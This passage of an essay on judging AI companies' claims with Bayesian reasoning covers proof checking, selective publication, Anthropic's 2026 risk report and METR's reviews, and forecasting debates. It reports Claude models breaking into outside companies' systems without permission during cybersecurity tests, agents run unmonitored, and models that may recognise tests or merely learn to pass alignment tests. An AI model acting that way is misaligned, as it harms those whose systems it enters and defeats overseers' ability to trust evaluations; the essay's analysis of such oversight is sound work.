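A speaker's motive matters because listeners use the statement as evidence of something they cannot see. Once they can see it for themselves, the motive no longer matters. If the company based its warning about the grid on the same test that the outside specialists ran, the warning adds nothing to their result. Even if the warning rested on separate knowledge, it would add little to strong evidence. Evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false raises a 10 per cent belief to 99.91 per cent, and adding the company's warning raises it to 99.94 per cent.

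OpenAI's mathematical proofs of 2026 come close to this ideal. The company had plenty to gain from announcing that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but a computer had checked the proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Anyone can run it, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on their commercial interests.

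Suppose a sceptic had given OpenAI's claim one chance in a thousand, and thought a checker might accept a false proof one time in a million. If the checker accepts the proof, the odds rise from 1 in 999 to about 1,000 to 1, so the sceptic should be 99.9 per cent sure of the claim. The most likely remaining flaw is that the statement given to the checker is not the problem mathematicians meant. People have to confirm that it is, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

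The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that others have independently verified the proof. Anthropic sold shares to the public that month, which would be a good reason to distrust almost any other announcement.

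Checking a proof does not verify the claims made alongside it. The public still depends on OpenAI to learn how many other problems its AI tried and failed to solve, how much people helped, and how well the same system does at research whose results no program can check. Anyone who concludes from the Navier–Stokes proof that AI can now do a scientist's job is again relying on the company's word, so the usual discount for hype applies.

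### When the company chooses what to show

Even real test results are much weaker evidence if an interested party chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 different tests of whether its model can attack a grid. A model with the ability would pass each test half the time, and a model without it would pass 5 per cent of the time by luck, so a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 10. The company publishes only its best result. If the model has the ability, it will almost certainly pass at least one test. If it does not, the chance of at least one lucky pass is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

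The likelihood ratio of the published success is therefore about 1.6, and belief rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The company's unsupported claim raised belief by almost exactly the same amount. Even if every published number is accurate, the publication as a whole can provide almost no evidence. A company that wanted to reassure people could likewise run 20 searches for danger and publish only the ones that found none. The solution is to have someone else choose the tests, or to have the company announce them beforehand and publish all the results.

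Records can also be incomplete without any intent to mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into outside companies' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material that METR, an outside organization, had requested. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The July count was honest, but it was weaker evidence than it looked.

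Some omissions are deliberate and declared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what it implies, so METR's motives and independence matter in the way Anthropic's otherwise would.

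The wording of public statements can be selective too. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was probably true, but it would have led readers to think the evidence was clearer, and the pace slower, than Anthropic believed. This is the reverse of hype, and it concerns a measure that people worried about losing control of AI watch closely.

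### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

The same August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, based on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it thought. The previous rating had been "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists.

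This reassurance comes from a company with products to sell, so on its own it should change a reader's belief very little. The earlier figures assume that the company would give the reassurance 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. On those figures, a reader who thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the risk was low would raise that to 83 per cent.

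METR's opinion is stronger evidence than the company's. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Because METR might well have reached the same verdict about a dangerous model, its agreement cannot have a large likelihood ratio. If METR would agree 90 per cent of the time when the risk was low and 45 per cent when it was not, its agreement, used in place of the company's word, would raise belief that the risk was low from 80 to 89 per cent.

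The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during its checks.

METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before, which makes its agreement more informative. Agreement from an evaluator that always agreed would have a likelihood ratio of 1. In March, METR (2026) doubted whether Anthropic's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough, so a clean result was weak evidence that a model was safe. In May, METR (2026) found in another review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic prepared revised versions both times.

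METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. Working safeguards would give some reassurance about the next model too, but a lack of capability gives none, and METR's own measurements show the length of tasks that AI can complete doubling every few months. The assurance therefore covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026 and weakens with each new one.

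This case also involved selective reporting. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

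Some statements in the report deserve far more weight than its overall rating. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring. No company would invent such things to improve its image. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds the document reassuring only on the assumption that Anthropic did not silently leave out something worse. A company that admits several failures is probably less likely to be hiding a larger one, but outsiders can only guess how much less.

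Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or merely taught them to pass. Nothing like a proof checker exists for this question, so people still have to judge the credibility of whoever is making the claims.

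### A lower probability or a later date

How a reader should adjust an inflated claim depends on how similar claims went wrong. If they mostly came true late, the reader should assign the claim a later date. For example, Todd found that AI company leaders' six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. If most never came true, as with the innovations on Gartner's charts, the reader should lower the claim's probability.

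Lowering a forecast's probability and extending its deadline lead to different behaviour when the original deadline passes. Suppose a company leader is 90 per cent sure that AI will be able to do something within six months. One reader lowers the probability to 45 per cent and keeps the date, while another keeps the 90 per cent but allows 18 months. After six months with no result, the first reader is likely to treat the matter as closed, while the second has learned little and is still watching. For forecasts of AI capability since 2021, the second reader would usually have done better.

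A forecaster cannot keep postponing the date forever, because each year without a result is also evidence against the claim. If a development has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly, and a 40 per cent chance of never arriving, then after five years without it, the chance that it will arrive in the remaining five is 30/70, or 43 per cent. After eight years it is 12/52, or 23 per cent. Someone who keeps postponing the date without lowering the probability is making the same mistake as Kurzweil and Zitron. A warning with no date is never marked down in this way, which is a good reason to ask whoever makes it what they expect to see, and by when.

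A later date for a danger mostly changes when to start taking precautions. If engineers need three years to protect a grid and the danger is expected in 2031, they have until 2028 to begin. The extra time lets them do the work more cheaply and learn more about the threat first. But a reader who takes "later than they say" to mean "never" will not start by 2028.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

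A probability is useful only for deciding what to do. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost

Suppose that shutting down the grid would cause a loss of $1 billion, and that keeping the model from the public for a few months would avert a fifth of that loss. The delay is worth $200 million if the danger is certain, $20 million if its probability is 10 per cent, and $2 million if it is 1 per cent.

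Now suppose a reader decides that the warning is mostly hype and cuts the probability from 10 to 1 per cent. If the delay costs 5, it was worth taking at 10 per cent but is not at 1 per cent. If it costs 1, it is worth taking at either probability. The break-even probability is the cost divided by 200, which is 2.5 per cent for the more expensive delay and 0.5 per cent for the cheaper one. A hype discount matters only if it lowers the probability below break-even, so cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent would not change either decision.

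The share of the loss averted needs as much justification as the probability. If the delay averted only a fiftieth of the loss, because criminals could soon get a similar model elsewhere, it would be worth 2 even at a probability of 10 per cent, the same result as a tenfold hype discount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar criticism of forecasts in general. Telling an official that something has a 20 per cent chance of happening does not help if the official needs to know whether a particular action would change it.

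A precaution can itself do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did in 1976. A delay might also keep a useful tool from the people defending the grid, which is Delangue's argument against restricting strong models.

Testing before acting can be worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. The outside test described earlier succeeds half the time if the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. If the model fails the test, belief falls from 10 to about 5.5 per cent, and the delay is still worth 11. If the delay costs 5, officials should take it whatever the result, so the test is a waste of money. If the delay costs 15, a failed test would mean it was no longer worth taking, and officials should pay up to about 3.6 for the test, taking both outcomes into account. Demanding more evidence therefore often makes sense before an expensive precaution, but less often before a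 cheap one.

Waiting is also risky when evidence arrives slowly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The rule suggests taking the less burdensome measures now and deciding in advance what evidence would justify the more burdensome ones. Sarma and colleagues propose specific triggers, including AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

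### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this approach when the danger is human extinction. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

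Estimates varied widely in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

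Track records cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Pooling many people's estimates doesn't help if they share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor think they do, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

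The essay *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that present data cannot fill the gap. Extrapolating from deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

Their concern is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build or publish should be able to explain its reasons to those who lose by it, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent does not do that. They also fear a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. If extinction is treated as an almost infinite loss, the same reasoning would justify any precaution, however small the probability. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the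 risk is negligible.

These are strong arguments against basing a drastic law on one number. They are weaker against using rough numbers at all, because a decision implies a probability even if nobody writes it down. An official who refuses the delay that costs 1 is acting as if the danger is less than 0.5 per cent likely. The tournament's estimates are unreliable, but they show where the disagreement matters. The table applies them to the delays in the grid example, only to illustrate the method.

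| Estimate of the danger | Value of the delay | Worth taking at a cost of 5? | Worth taking at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert at the 75th percentile, 12% | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Median AI expert, 3% | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecaster at the 75th percentile, 1% | 2 | No | Yes |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% | 0.76 | No | No |
| AI expert at the 25th percentile, 0.25% | 0.5 | No | No |

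Everyone in the table would support a delay that cost 0.1 and nobody would support one that cost 30, even though their estimates differ almost fiftyfold. For costs between those extremes, the differences matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers should not be relied on much.

A reader of their essay raised the most awkward question for them, which is whether uncertainty also weakens their own case. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The reader suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Anyone who discounts warnings for hype faces the same difficulty. Cutting a risk estimate by 90 per cent is a numerical judgement about an unprecedented event, and it needs as much justification as the original figure.

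Another response is to report how much evidence supports an estimate. Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so you can be 17 per cent confident of rolling one. The three unseen sides might also have stars, so a star is up to 67 per cent plausible. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the estimate is 33 per cent. All three answers are correct, and for AI most of the evidence is still unseen.

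Lohn proposes splitting each estimate into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Someone who gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction may mean 25, 75 and 0 per cent, which is a confident opinion that it probably won't happen. They may instead mean 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 per cent, which also gives 25 per cent because 0.1 is a quarter of the two certainties combined, but means they have almost no evidence either way. An official should want to know which they mean, because more research is unlikely to change the first estimate but could change the second a great deal.

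Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already work without agreed probabilities. They pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, such as a war over Taiwan, and plan for those even if they think them unlikely. This avoids false precision, though planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on.

The dispute may also be narrower than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones in AI capability because people can check them. They write that if they expected machines to match human intelligence before 2040, in a stronger sense than passing exams, they would favour making the safe arrival of such machines a global priority. Much of the disagreement over the risk therefore depends on a forecast about capability. On tests at least, progress since 2024 has been faster than most forecasters expected.

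### Responsible scepticism

Williams counts Narayanan among the people who practise what he calls responsible AI scepticism, and is broadly sympathetic to it. Williams is sceptical of the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards.

His first reason for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, and this would be the largest and fastest change in human history. Suppose a sceptic starts with a prior of 1 per cent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, as strong as the outside test of the grid attack, would raise that only to 9 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take a ratio of 99. A low prior is a legitimate reason to be sceptical, and it does not depend on anybody's motives.

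Williams thinks the evidence has become considerable, however. He cites the lengthening tasks that AI can complete, the proofs, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself. How far this should move sceptics depends on what they expected. Those who thought AI was about to stall should change their minds drastically, but those who expected rapid progress on tests and slow change in the economy also predicted most of this evidence, so its likelihood ratio is much closer to 1 for them. METR's finding is the exception, since it bears directly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

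A responsible sceptic, in his account, does not dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete or deny what they can plainly do. The strongest sceptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, not direction. That supports a later date and a smaller effect, but gives little support to a probability near zero.

He also thinks that none of the arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the people they call crazy might be right. In his view, that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A sceptic who thought the grid attack only 5 per cent likely would still value the delay at 10, and should support it at a cost of 5.
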